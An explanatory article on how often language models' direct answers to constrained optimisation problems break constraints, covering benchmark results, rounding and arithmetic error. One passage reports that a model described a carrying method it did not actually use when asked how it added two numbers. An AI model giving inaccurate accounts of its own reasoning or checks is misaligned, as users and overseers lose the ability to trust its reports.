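# Why language models' direct answers to constrained optimisation problems are often infeasible, and what external solvers change

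## What are a feasible solution, an optimal solution and a solver?

Constrained optimisation is the branch of mathematics concerned with finding the best of the choices that satisfy a set of fixed conditions. A company deciding where to open warehouses and a hospital assigning nurses to shifts both face such problems. Each wants to minimise some quantity, usually a cost, while staying within limits such as a budget or a legal maximum of working hours. For decades people have used specialised algorithms for these calculations, and the algorithms now come packaged in programs called solvers. Users can also describe the problem in ordinary words to a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for the numbers, but those numbers often break one of the conditions.

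### The general form

Textbooks state a constrained problem in a standard form. The version below follows Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, with a last line added for quantities that come only in whole units:

```
minimise    f(x)
subject to  g_i(x) ≤ 0    for i = 1, ..., m
            h_j(x) = 0    for j = 1, ..., p
            some of the x_k are whole numbers
```

Here x is a list of decision variables, the quantities to choose. The function f is the objective, and each line under it is a constraint. The form also covers maximisation and "at least" conditions. Maximising a profit is the same as minimising its negative. Multiplying by −1 turns an "at least" condition into an "at most" condition, as Beck and Guttmann-Beck point out in *A First Course in Linear Optimization*.

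A feasible solution is an assignment of values to the variables that meets every constraint. An optimal solution is a feasible solution for which no other feasible solution has a better objective value. In this field, "solution" means any complete set of values, so Da Ros, Di Gaspero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, call a solution infeasible if it violates at least one constraint. A problem is itself infeasible if no set of values meets all its constraints.

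Linear programs and mixed-integer programs are two common types of optimisation problem. In a linear program, the variables are continuous, meaning they can take fractional values, and the objective and constraints are weighted sums of them. In a mixed-integer program, some variables must be whole numbers. In warehouse location, a typical example, the variable for opening a site must be 1 (yes) or 0 (no), while the share of a customer's demand that the site serves can be any fraction.

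### A two-variable example

Suppose a workshop makes desks and cabinets. A desk takes 6 hours of labour and 1 sheet of plywood and earns a profit of 5, in hundreds of dollars. A cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 sheets and earns 4. The workshop has 24 hours of labour and 6 sheets of plywood for the week. With x desks and y cabinets, the problem is:

```
maximise    5x + 4y
subject to  6x + 4y ≤ 24    (labour)
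             x + 2y ≤ 6     (plywood)
             x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0
```

If x and y may be fractions, this is a linear program. The feasible plans fill a four-sided region, and at least one corner of such a region is always optimal. The corners are (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 1.5), with profits of 0, 20, 12 and 21, so the best plan is three desks and one and a half cabinets.

The workshop can't sell half a cabinet, so x and y must be whole numbers. Rounding the fractional solution in either direction fails to give the optimum. Rounding up to (3, 2) would need 26 hours of labour and 7 sheets of plywood, but only 24 hours and 6 sheets are available. Rounding down to (3, 1) fits within both limits but earns only 19. The optimum is (4, 0), with a profit of 20. The workshop uses all its labour to make four desks and no cabinets, leaving two sheets of plywood unused. Boyd and Vandenberghe list "relax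 and round", which means ignoring the whole-number condition and rounding afterwards, as a heuristic for mixed-integer programs, a rule of thumb with no guarantees.

| Plan (x, y) | Labour (limit 24) | Plywood (limit 6) | Profit | Feasible with whole units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1.5) | 24 | 6 | 21 | No, half a cabinet |
| (3, 2) | 26 | 7 | 23 | No |
| (3, 1) | 22 | 5 | 19 | Yes |
| (4, 0) | 24 | 4 | 20 | Yes, and optimal |
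| (0, 5) | 20 | 10 | 20 | No |

Only thirteen whole-number plans are feasible here, so anyone can check the answer by listing them. Listing quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. Beck and Guttmann-Beck note that a salesman who must visit n cities and return home has (n − 1)! possible routes, which is more than 10^17 for 20 cities.

### Optimality gap and tolerance

The usual measure of how good a plan is compares its objective value with the best possible one. Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, a benchmark of optimisation problems that language models must answer directly, define the optimality gap as

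```
gap(x) = (f(x) − f(x*)) / |f(x*)|
```

where x* is the optimal solution, with the sign reversed for maximisation. The plan (3, 1) earns 19 out of a possible 20, so its gap is 5%.

The gap measures only the objective. Five cabinets and no desks, the last row of the table, earn exactly 20, so the gap is zero. This plan respects the labour limit, but it needs 10 sheets of plywood and the workshop has only 6. The plan (3, 2) has a gap of −15%, which means its profit is higher than the optimum, so it must violate a constraint. You can't tell from a zero or small positive gap whether a plan is feasible. Tso and colleagues therefore measure the quality of the objective only for feasible solutions, and they count an answer as infeasible whether it violates one constraint or all of them.

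In practice, programs count a solution as feasible if it violates no constraint by more than a small tolerance. They need this tolerance because computers store most numbers with limited precision, so a sum that should equal 24 may come out as 24.0000000001. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a page from the manual of a widely used commercial solver, gives a default tolerance of 10^-6 for constraints and says that a variable counts as whole if it lies within 10^-5 of a whole number. These tolerances are absolute, so their practical meaning depends on the units. A tolerance of 10^-6 allows a violation of about four milliseconds if the workshop records labour in hours, but about four seconds if it records labour in thousands of hours.

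Researchers who test language models also have to choose a tolerance for constraint violations. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, treat 10^-6 as typical for inequalities but allow between 10^-4 and 10^-2 for equalities. Feasibility rates from different studies are comparable only if the tolerances are similar.

### Solvers and verifiers

A solver is a program that searches for the optimal solution of a formulation, which is the problem's variables, objective and constraints written in mathematics or code. Common solvers besides Gurobi are SCIP and Google's OR-Tools CP-SAT. Many solvers use what Da Ros and colleagues call complete methods. Given enough time, a complete method finds a feasible solution if one exists, and the best solution it has found when the search ends is guaranteed to be optimal. Heuristics give up that guarantee to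 run faster.

Beck and Guttmann-Beck recount how, around 1940, the economist George Stigler used a heuristic to look for the cheapest diet that would meet a soldier's nutritional needs, and found one that cost $39.93 a year. In 1947 nine clerks with mechanical calculators applied the newly invented simplex method to the same problem, which had 77 variables and 9 constraints, and took 120 person-days to find the optimum, $39.69. A personal computer can now solve linear programs with hundreds of thousands of variables and constraints in a fraction of a second. Mixed-integer programs remain much harder, and some are too hard for any solver to finish in the time available.

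A verifier checks a proposed solution by testing each constraint and recomputing the objective value. For (3, 2) this takes three short sums and doesn't require a method for finding a better plan. In *ConstraintBench*, the verifier works from the raw decision variables and ignores any profit or cost the language model reported, because a model can give the right plan with the wrong total, or the reverse. A verifier can establish on its own that a plan is feasible, but to establish that the plan is optimal it also needs a reference value, which normally comes from a solver.

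### How a language model arrives at numbers

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If the answer is "x = 3, y = 2", the model has already written the 3 by the time it reaches y, and ordinary generation does not go back to change it. There is also no separate step that adds up the labour and compares it with 24. The model has to do any such check within its own computation or in text it writes along the way.

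Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. In these steps, the model can try a plan, add up the hours and reject the plan if it does not fit. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as examples. The model generates the chain token by token, like all its output, so a mistake in the addition can carry through to the final numbers.

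### Direct answering and formulate-and-solve

There are two ways to use a language model on the workshop's problem. In direct answering, the model itself states the values of the decision variables, without running code or a solver. It might reply that the workshop should make 4 desks and no cabinets for a profit of $2,000 or, just as fluently, 3 desks and 2 cabinets for a profit of $2,300. The form of the replies doesn't show which one is usable, so the reader has to redo the sums to find out.

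In formulate-and-solve, the model writes a formulation and a solver computes the solution. For SCIP, which accepts instructions in the programming language Python, the model would return something like this:

```python
from pyscipopt import Model

m = Model()
x = m.addVar("desks", vtype="INTEGER", lb=0)
y = m.addVar("cabinets", vtype="INTEGER", lb=0)
m.setObjective(5*x + 4*y, "maximize")
m.addCons(6*x + 4*y <= 24)   # labour
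m.addCons(x + 2*y <= 6)      # plywood
m.optimize()
print(m.getVal(x), m.getVal(y), m.getObjVal())
```

Running the program gives 4, 0 and 20. The benchmark in *OptiBench Meets ReSocratic* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works this way. A language model reads the question and writes the code, a Python interpreter runs it, and the model then copies the numbers from the output into its answer.

The language model now writes the code and the solver picks the values 4 and 0, so the model's mistakes can arise in the code rather than in the values. If the model writes CONTINUOUS where the example has INTEGER, the solver will return (3, 1.5), which is optimal for the problem as coded but infeasible for the workshop, because 1.5 is not a whole number. Peran and colleagues likewise say that a solver's guarantees hold if the formulation is correct, and they list no formal guarantees for direct answers.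 An answer no longer counts as direct if a chat assistant runs a script in the background before replying, even though the user may see no difference.

Researchers working on formulation got a shared test in 2022, when more than 150 teams registered for a contest in turning word problems into linear programs (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, *NL4Opt Competition*, 2023). In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues had models propose solutions directly over repeated rounds, with the earlier scores in the prompt. They stated that they did not intend the method to outperform specialised solvers.

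People still have understandable reasons to ask a language model for the numbers directly. Formulating a problem takes training. Ramamonjison and colleagues describe the usual process, in which someone who knows the business explains the problem, an expert in operations research extracts the variables, objective and constraints, and the result then has to be written in a modelling language that a solver can read. Someone planning next week's shifts may not have an expert or a solver. Peran and colleagues remark that many such users do not even know that they are posing an optimisation problem. A chat assistant lets them describe it in ordinary prose.

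Direct generation is also fast. *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026) recommends it for networks whose objectives or conditions change rapidly, because a single pass through the model yields a candidate without retraining. The survey also warns that the output is probabilistic and can violate constraints, and describes the method as better suited to soft constraints, which can be exceeded at some penalty. The workshop's labour limit may be soft if somebody is willing to stay two hours longer, but the plywood limit is fixed at least until the next delivery.

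## How often do language models' direct answers break constraints?

In 2026, three groups of researchers described optimisation problems in ordinary prose, asked language models for solutions and checked every answer with a verifier. They measured the feasibility rate, which is the share of all attempted problems for which the model returned a feasible solution. The best model reached 65% on the ConstraintBench benchmark, more than 95% on NLCO and 56% on SCHEDBench, where the models averaged 15%. Several models were tested on two of these benchmarks and scored far higher on one than on the other, so differences between models can't explain all of the variation.

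### The three benchmarks

Tso and colleagues at the company Haladir published ConstraintBench in February 2026. It has 200 tasks, 20 in each of ten areas of business planning. A language model wrote each scenario and its data, Gurobi solved the formal version, and the researchers kept a task only if Gurobi proved its solution optimal. In one facility-location task, a car-parts company must choose which distribution centres to open. Every dealership must lie within 50 distance units of the centre that serves it, two particular centres can't both operate, and the company may open the airport site only if it also opens another named site. Six models each had one attempt per task, with no feedback, and had to answer in a fixed format.

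Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced the NLCO benchmark the same month in *Reasoning in a Combinatorial and Constrained World*. It covers 43 classic problem types from routing, packing, scheduling and similar fields, with 50 instances of each type in each of three sizes, or 6,450 in all. Most of the data came from established libraries, but the researchers cut it down to a scale that a language model could plausibly handle, so even a "large" delivery route has only 16 to 25 stops. They then wrote the numbers into everyday stories, for example about postal carriers whose mailbags hold a limited load. They tested thirteen models, three of them both with and without a reasoning mode.

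In August, Sharma and Sharma (2026) presented *SCHEDBench*, a test made up entirely of scheduling problems. Its 1,132 instances come at full size from the libraries that operations researchers use to compare algorithms. In job-shop scheduling, each job passes through several machines in a fixed order, and each machine handles one job at a time. These instances range from 6 jobs on 6 machines to 100 jobs on 100 machines. In project scheduling, activities share limited resources, and some must finish before others can start. The single-mode version has 32 to 122 activities, each with one fixed duration and resource need. The multi-mode version has 12 to 32 activities, and the planner also chooses how to carry out each one. The remaining instances are nurse rosters and university timetables. A program turned every instance into prose by filling in sentence templates.

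### Feasibility rates

On ConstraintBench, GPT-5.2-pro was feasible on 65.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 on 64.0%, a difference of two tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini both reached 50.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 49.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 44.5%. With only 200 tasks, each of these rates has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The results vary much more by type of problem than by model:

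| ConstraintBench domain | Feasible, average of six models (%) | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Production mix | 83.3 | 56.7 |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2 | 10.8 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7 | 34.2 |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8 | 42.5 |
| Portfolio | 66.7 | 10.0 |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| Bin packing | 26.7 | 14.2 |
| Project planning | 8.3 | 2.5 |
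| Crew assignment | 0.8 | 0.0 |

In crew assignment, which involves dividing workers' hours among jobs, only one of the six models' 120 answers was feasible. A model's rank in one domain is a poor predictor of its rank in another. o4-mini had the highest feasibility rate of any model on order fulfilment (90%) and the lowest on shift scheduling (55%), while Claude Opus 4.6 gave feasible answers to 90% of the facility-location tasks and 10% of the vehicle-routing tasks.

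Project planning, crew assignment and bin packing accounted for about 80% of the 4,314 broken constraints that Tso and colleagues counted. In other domains, the answers were often close to usable. In vehicle routing, the models built valid routes but delivered to customers outside the agreed hours. In portfolio tasks, they missed secondary requirements such as keeping at least 25% of the money in defensive assets. In facility location, they tended to open slightly too many sites and exceed the budget.

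Feasibility rates on NLCO are much higher. The best models gave feasible answers to about 99% of small instances. On large ones, GPT-5.1 reached 95.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 95.4%. Small models did far worse. With its reasoning mode off, Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, gave feasible answers to 64.2% of the small instances and 37.4% of the large ones.

On SCHEDBench, GPT-5.5 produced a feasible schedule for 55.9% of instances and Gemini 3 Flash for 29.5%. The other eleven models managed 25% or less, and the average across all thirteen was 15.2%. GPT-5.5 found feasible schedules for all 80 hard job-shop instances, but for only 4% of the 200 hard single-mode project instances. GPT-5.4 came last, with 42 feasible schedules out of 1,132, and 39 of those were for one set of nurse rosters in which many of the rules are preferences that a schedule can break for a penalty. The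 thirteen models averaged 97% on the easy rosters in that set.

*Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) reports similar figures for 300 of the SCHEDBench instances. GPT-5.5's direct answers were feasible on 57.0% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 8.3% and Claude Opus 4.6's on 4.7%. On the full set, Sonnet had reached 12.8% and Opus 8.9%.

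### How good the feasible answers were

Feasible answers on ConstraintBench averaged 89 to 96% of the optimal objective value, depending on the model. That is a modest result because, as Tso and colleagues point out, simple methods often get within 5 or 10% of the optimum on such problems once they have a feasible solution, and the last few percent are the hard part. GPT-5.2-pro gave answers that were feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum on 30.5% of the tasks, and no other model exceeded 21.5%. In facility location, the 102 feasible answers were a median of 9.4% from the optimum, and the best was 0.8% from it.

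The same thing happened on NLCO. GPT-5.1 found the optimum for 90.9% of the small instances and 57.2% of the large ones, and Gemini 3 Flash for 91.6% and 60.9%. The gap between feasible and optimal answers was very large for the travelling salesman problem, where any list that names each city exactly once is a feasible tour. Averaged over all models, 91% of answers to the problem's large instances were feasible and 5% were optimal.

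A feasible schedule can also be very bad. Sharma and Sharma give a job-shop instance in which ten film scenes must pass through five crew stations, and the best possible schedule takes 590 hours. Finishing each scene before starting the next would also meet every constraint, but it would take 2,507 hours, which is a gap of 325% from the best possible time. GPT-5.5's feasible schedules on SCHEDBench had a median gap of 10.5% and a mean gap of 741%, so a minority of them must have been extremely poor. Its perfect score on hard job-shop instances therefore shows that it can avoid conflicts, but is weaker evidence that its schedules are good enough to use.

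On ConstraintBench, models gave the wrong objective value for their own plans on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, depending on the model. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro gave a correct assignment but an objective value 2.3 times the true one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview sometimes gave portfolio returns in the wrong unit, such as 105.7 instead of 0.1057. Anyone who asks for several plans and picks the one with the best stated value could therefore pick the wrong one, even if all of them are feasible.

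### Instance size and constraint type

Four models took part in two of the three benchmarks:

| Model | ConstraintBench (%) | NLCO, small / large (%) | SCHEDBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 50.5 | 98.9 / 92.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | – | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 98.8 / 95.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 78.8 / 52.7 | 4.5 |

The low scores on SCHEDBench are probably due to the size of its problems. Even its smallest single-mode instances have more tasks than the largest project-scheduling instances in NLCO, which have 21. Within SCHEDBench, GPT-5.5's answers were feasible on 57% of the single-mode instances with about 30 activities, 23% of those with about 60, and 4% of those with 90 or more. Feasibility also declined with size among NLCO's smaller problems. The average over all models fell from 71% on job-shop problems with two to five jobs to 44% on those with nine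 to twelve.

But size can't be the whole explanation. The job-shop instances in SCHEDBench average 696 constraints and the single-mode project instances average 322, yet GPT-5.5's answers were feasible on 98% of the job-shop instances and 22% of the project instances.

Feasibility also depends heavily on the type of constraint. NLCO allows a fairly clean comparison because it includes two versions of the travelling salesman problem with the same number of stops, a plain one and one with time windows, where the traveller must reach each stop within a given period. Averaged over all models, feasibility fell from 97% on small instances to 91% on large ones in the plain version, and from 72% to 19% with time windows. Jiang and colleagues also sorted the infeasible answers by the type of constraint they broke, and constraints on timing and order were the largest group, at 32%. Combining more types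 of constraint in one problem made little difference by comparison. On large instances, average feasibility was 73.6% for problems with one type and 70.7% for problems with two.

The benchmarks therefore disagree partly because they contain different types of problem. NLCO includes many problems in which the model only has to choose items from a list, while SCHEDBench consists entirely of schedules and rosters. The average for either benchmark depends on how many problems of each type the researchers included.

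### Reasoning settings and output limits

o4-mini did much better on NLCO than on ConstraintBench, although both tests used high reasoning effort. This setting controls how much a reasoning model writes before it answers, and it can vary between tests of the same model. Since it was the same here, the tasks or the checking must have differed.

Some of the low scores on SCHEDBench may be due to models answering without reasoning first. Sharma and Sharma ran the models on their default settings and instructed them to output only the schedule, with no explanation or reasoning. Models that reason in a separate hidden step could still do so, but those without one had to write the first start time with no working. One such model, Llama 4 Maverick, was instructed on NLCO to think step by step and write out its reasoning. Sharma and Sharma do not report which of their thirteen models reasoned by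 default, and they leave the effect of longer reasoning to future work.

Results for GPT-5.4 suggest that reasoning could have a large effect. On SCHEDBench, the model produced no feasible schedule for any of the 262 job-shop instances. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, tested it with reasoning mode on, and it found an optimal schedule for 77.0% of their job-shop instances. Similarly, 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's job-shop answers were feasible on ConstraintBench, where it reasoned at length, but none were feasible on SCHEDBench. The instances differ in both comparisons, so neither isolates the effect of reasoning. Still, the SCHEDBench rates are not a reliable measure of the best these models can do.

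Limits on output length matter less. An attempt that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer counts as infeasible. On ConstraintBench, the limit was 64,000 tokens, and 18 of the 1,200 attempts ended this way. In total, 22 attempts gave no readable answer for any reason. Claude Opus 4.6 made 13 of them, and excluding those 13 would raise its feasibility rate from 49% to 52%. On SCHEDBench, the verifier could read 99.6% of the answers, so almost all the failures there are complete or partial schedules that break a rule. The limit mattered more on NLCO, where some models were allowed only 8,192 tokens and 12.6% of the infeasible results came from models that ran out.

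### Task wording

The wording of a problem can also change the result, and Sharma and Sharma tested this directly. They wrote 470 of their instances in two ways. The plain version used standard names and a standard order. The varied version changed the names to fit a theme such as film production, rephrased the sentences and shuffled the constraints. The numbers and the rules stayed the same. The average feasibility rate fell from 26.1% to 21.5%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. Almost all of GPT-5.5's loss was in project scheduling:

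| Problem family (instances) | GPT-5.5, plain wording (%) | GPT-5.5, varied wording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Job-shop (100) | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Project, multi-mode (100) | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| Project, single-mode (100) | 82.0 | 20.0 |
| Nurse rosters, NSPLib (80) | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| Nurse rosters, INRC (69) | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Timetables (21) | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The overall SCHEDBench rates, including the 4% on hard single-mode projects, come from problems with varied wording. With plain wording, GPT-5.5 could schedule most of the single-mode projects in the sample, so size alone did not cause its failures. Two annotators compared 100 of the varied texts with the original data and found no errors of meaning, so the texts seem to contain all the necessary information, which the model fails to use. People who type in their own problems don't follow a uniform template, so the lower rate for varied wording may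 be the better guide to ordinary use.

It is less clear which change is responsible. When Sharma and Sharma made one change at a time, shuffling the constraints had the clearest effect. In five of the thirteen models, it changed the number of violations by more than the random variation between different versions of the same text. GPT-5.5 was not one of the five, and no single change affected its result on the median instance. However, GPT-5.5's overall loss amounts to fewer than a quarter of the instances, which is too few to move a median.

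Some of ConstraintBench's prompts may omit requirements that its verifier checks. Gurobi's proof of optimality applies to the formal version of a task, so it doesn't establish that the prompt includes the same rules. In two domains, nearly all the models made the same mistake, as one would expect if the prompt were unclear.

In one of these domains, project planning, the models had to give a start and a finish period for each task. The six models broke 1,412 constraints in 120 answers, about twelve per answer, and most of the error messages read "duration too short". Tso and colleagues conclude that the models systematically misunderstand how durations work, but a mismatch in counting conventions could also produce these errors. A three-period task that starts in period 1 ends in period 3 if the first and last periods both count, and in period 4 if the finish is the start plus the duration.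 If a model used the first convention and the verifier used the second, the verifier would reject every task in an otherwise sound plan. The wording can't have made the problem impossible, since GPT-5.2 produced 5 feasible plans out of 20.

The other is bin packing, which means fitting items into containers of limited capacity. The most common error there was a reference to a bin that did not exist, such as "b2-1". Tso and colleagues call this hallucination, meaning that the models invented names instead of using those in the prompt. But if the prompt listed bins by type, "b2-1" could also be a natural label for the first of several identical bins of type b2. On NLCO, bin packing was one of the easier problems, with an average feasibility rate of 98% on small instances and 83% on large ones, even though the average includes several weak models. NLCO's bin-packing answers are lists of groups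 of items, so there are no bin names to get wrong. ConstraintBench may also have had extra rules that made its packing problems harder. GPT-5.2-pro got 70% of the ConstraintBench packing problems right, which again suggests that the prompts were usable.

The paper prints a prompt for only one domain, facility location, so it doesn't show which reading is right. Without project planning and bin packing, the average feasibility rate on ConstraintBench would rise from 54% to 63%, and GPT-5.2-pro's from 65% to 72%. Unclear wording in those two domains could therefore account for some of the failures, but the best model would still break a constraint in more than a quarter of its answers. A single unclear sentence is less likely to explain the failures in crew assignment, where the models broke 38 different kinds of rule.

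### Which models the figures describe

The newest model in the three benchmarks is the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. They don't include OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, and the rates for those models may be higher. *AlgoWorlds* (2026) tests some models released after GPT-5.5, but as agents that can use tools, so their answers aren't direct. Claude Opus 4.8's answers were feasible in 96.3% of cases and optimal in 38.6%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were feasible in 97.5% and optimal in 38.2%.

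## Why do small numerical errors make an answer infeasible?

A language model can choose the right method, get almost the right numbers and still give an infeasible answer. This mostly happens in problems with continuous variables, such as amounts of money, power or material, where the values must add up almost exactly to a fixed total. Arithmetic mistakes can affect any type of problem, but rounding can't explain the failures on schedules, where start times are whole numbers.

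### Rounding

Suppose a model writes K values, each rounded to d decimals. Each value is off by at most half a unit in the last place, or 10^-d / 2. If all the errors have the same sign, the sum is off by K times as much. Normally they partly cancel. An error that is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range has a standard deviation of 10^-d / √12, and adding up K independent errors multiplies the standard deviation by √K. The error in the sum is therefore:

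```
at worst     K × 10^-d / 2
typically    10^-d × √(K/12)
```

For 100 values, this gives:

| Decimals | Worst error in the sum | Typical error in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| 8 | 0.0000005 | 0.00000003 |

The usual tolerance is 10^-6. Rounding to two decimals typically produces an error almost 30,000 times the tolerance, and even six decimals are not enough. If the constraint gives the variables weights larger than 1, the errors grow in proportion.

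Equality constraints are the most vulnerable, because an error in either direction breaks them. Inequalities that bind at the optimum, meaning that the best solution uses the whole limit, are the next most vulnerable, because a random error breaks them about half the time. In the workshop example, suppose there are 25 hours of labour instead of 24 and the workshop can make fractions of a cabinet. The best plan is then 3.25 desks and 1.375 cabinets, which uses all the labour and plywood. Rounding 1.375 to 1.38 increases the requirements to 25.02 hours and 6.01 sheets, which breaks both limits. A constraint with spare capacity breaks only if the error exceeds the spare amount.

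Rounding is much less likely to violate a bound on one variable than a constraint that combines several, because only one value is rounded. Rounding to two decimals also can't push a value past a bound that has two decimals or fewer. If x is at most 1.1, so is its rounded value.

Choosing carefully which values to round up and which to round down can avoid the problem. Three equal shares of 100 add up to 99.99 if each is rounded to 33.33, but making the last one 33.34 fixes the total. Guo and Bereyhi print a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Flash had to round 50 values, all ending in .6, to whole numbers. It rounded 30 up and 20 down, so the errors cancelled exactly. This is harder when the same values appear in several constraints, because correcting one total can break another.

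Researchers can also match the tolerance to the number of decimals. In *Large Language Models as Amortized Pareto-Front Generators for Constrained Bi-Objective Convex Optimization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model write values to four decimals and set the tolerance at 0.00005, the largest error from rounding one such value. This allows for rounding in bounds on a single variable, but a plain sum of 20 values could still be off by 0.001, or 20 times the tolerance.

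### How language models do arithmetic

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The model follows two routes in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other finds the exact last digit from what amounts to a memorised table, in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's statement that it has checked a total is therefore weak evidence that it did.

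Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three smaller models and found that they represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. It combines a straight line, which gives the number's size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Mathematically, the number a becomes a weighted combination of these terms:

```
a,  cos(2πa/T),  sin(2πa/T)     for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
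```

Adding works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 36 sits at position 6, and adding 59 turns the hand nine places further, to 5. On the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, Llama 3.1 8B was right 98.0% of the time, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 study of the same Llama model, reports that large circles are somewhat imprecise. Neighbouring numbers on the circle with period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart, and the odd–even circle probably helps the model tell 17 from 16 and 18.

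Carries cause trouble in longer sums. People add from right to left, but a model writes its answer from left to right, so it may have to write the first digit before it has worked out whether a carry will reach it. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the ones produce a carry. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters look only one digit ahead and effectively guess if the next column doesn't settle the carry. They did not test larger models. This rule predicts a correct first digit in 97.4% of sums of two three-digit numbers, close to what they measured. For four numbers it predicts 87.8%, because the carries can be larger, and accuracy kept falling as the sums grew to eleven numbers. Checking a budget requires sums like these, and one missed carry can make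 the total wrong by a large amount, such as 302 instead of 402 in the example above.

Models also read and write numbers in pieces, called tokens. Qwen models and early Llama models use one token for each digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found single-digit tokens in only one of the models it tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting 1234567 into three-digit tokens from the left gives 123, 456 and 7, so the value of each token depends on how many digits follow it. Earlier experiments found that arithmetic was more accurate with single-digit tokens or with splitting from the right.

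Splitting numbers into tokens can also affect comparisons. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the well-known example of models rating 9.11 above 9.9, apparently because the tokens after the decimal point are often 11 and 9. But tokens are only part of the explanation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that models with three-digit tokens still process sums digit by digit internally, and that they got at least 99% of simple additions right. Xu and colleagues point to another cause, the standard training objective, which scores the predicted token and so treats a nearby number and a distant one as equally wrong.

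Leading models have largely overcome the simplest of these problems. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all the models were perfect at sorting and finding the largest number, and excellent at adding two numbers. Multiplication and division were much harder. Without extended reasoning, no model scored above 60% on these tasks, where the score is roughly the share of digits that are correct before the first error. Reasoning models did better, but they needed 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

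Checking a constraint with a weight on each of 100 variables takes 100 multiplications. If each multiplication takes 5,000 tokens, one check would take 500,000 tokens, almost eight times the output limit on ConstraintBench. Everyday data have fewer digits and should need far fewer tokens, but a model could still save many tokens by estimating some of the products instead of working them all out.

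### Errors that carry over into later steps

In many calculations, each step uses the result of the one before. The arrival time at the last stop of a delivery route, for example, depends on every travel time and wait along the way. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting all t steps right is p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, this chance falls below one half after 69 steps.

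Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a running sum. The prompt lists words with values between −99 and 99, and in each turn the model looks up one word and adds its value to the total. Without written reasoning, even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per step also fell as the runs went on, partly because the models were more likely to make new mistakes when the conversation already contained old ones. The researchers confirmed this effect by planting wrong totals in earlier turns.

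Qwen3's reasoning versions did not have this weakness. The study also measured how many values a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six without written reasoning. Accumulated errors are therefore a much bigger problem for some models than for others.

Many numerical algorithms also work in repeated rounds, each of which improves on the last estimate. Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, warn that if a language model tries to follow such an algorithm, a small rounding error in one round enters the equations of the next and grows. However, in their example, the Newton–Raphson method, a later round can correct an earlier error because every round recalculates how far the current estimate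 is from satisfying the original equations. The final estimate can still only be as accurate as this recalculation, and a language model can make mistakes there too.

### Sharing power among channels

Guo and Bereyhi's experiments, published in October 2026, show what these errors do to complete answers. In their main problem, a transmitter has a total power P to divide among K channels. Channel i has a noise level f_i, and giving it power x_i produces a data rate of log2(1 + x_i/f_i). The problem is:

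```
maximise    Σ log2(1 + x_i/f_i)
subject to  Σ x_i ≤ P
            x_i ≥ 0    for i = 1, ..., K
```

The optimal solution is known as water-filling. Picture a tank with an uneven floor, where the height of the floor at each channel is its noise level. If you pour in P units of water, the depth at each channel is the best power for it:

```
x_i = max(μ − f_i, 0),    with the water level μ chosen so that Σ x_i = P
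```

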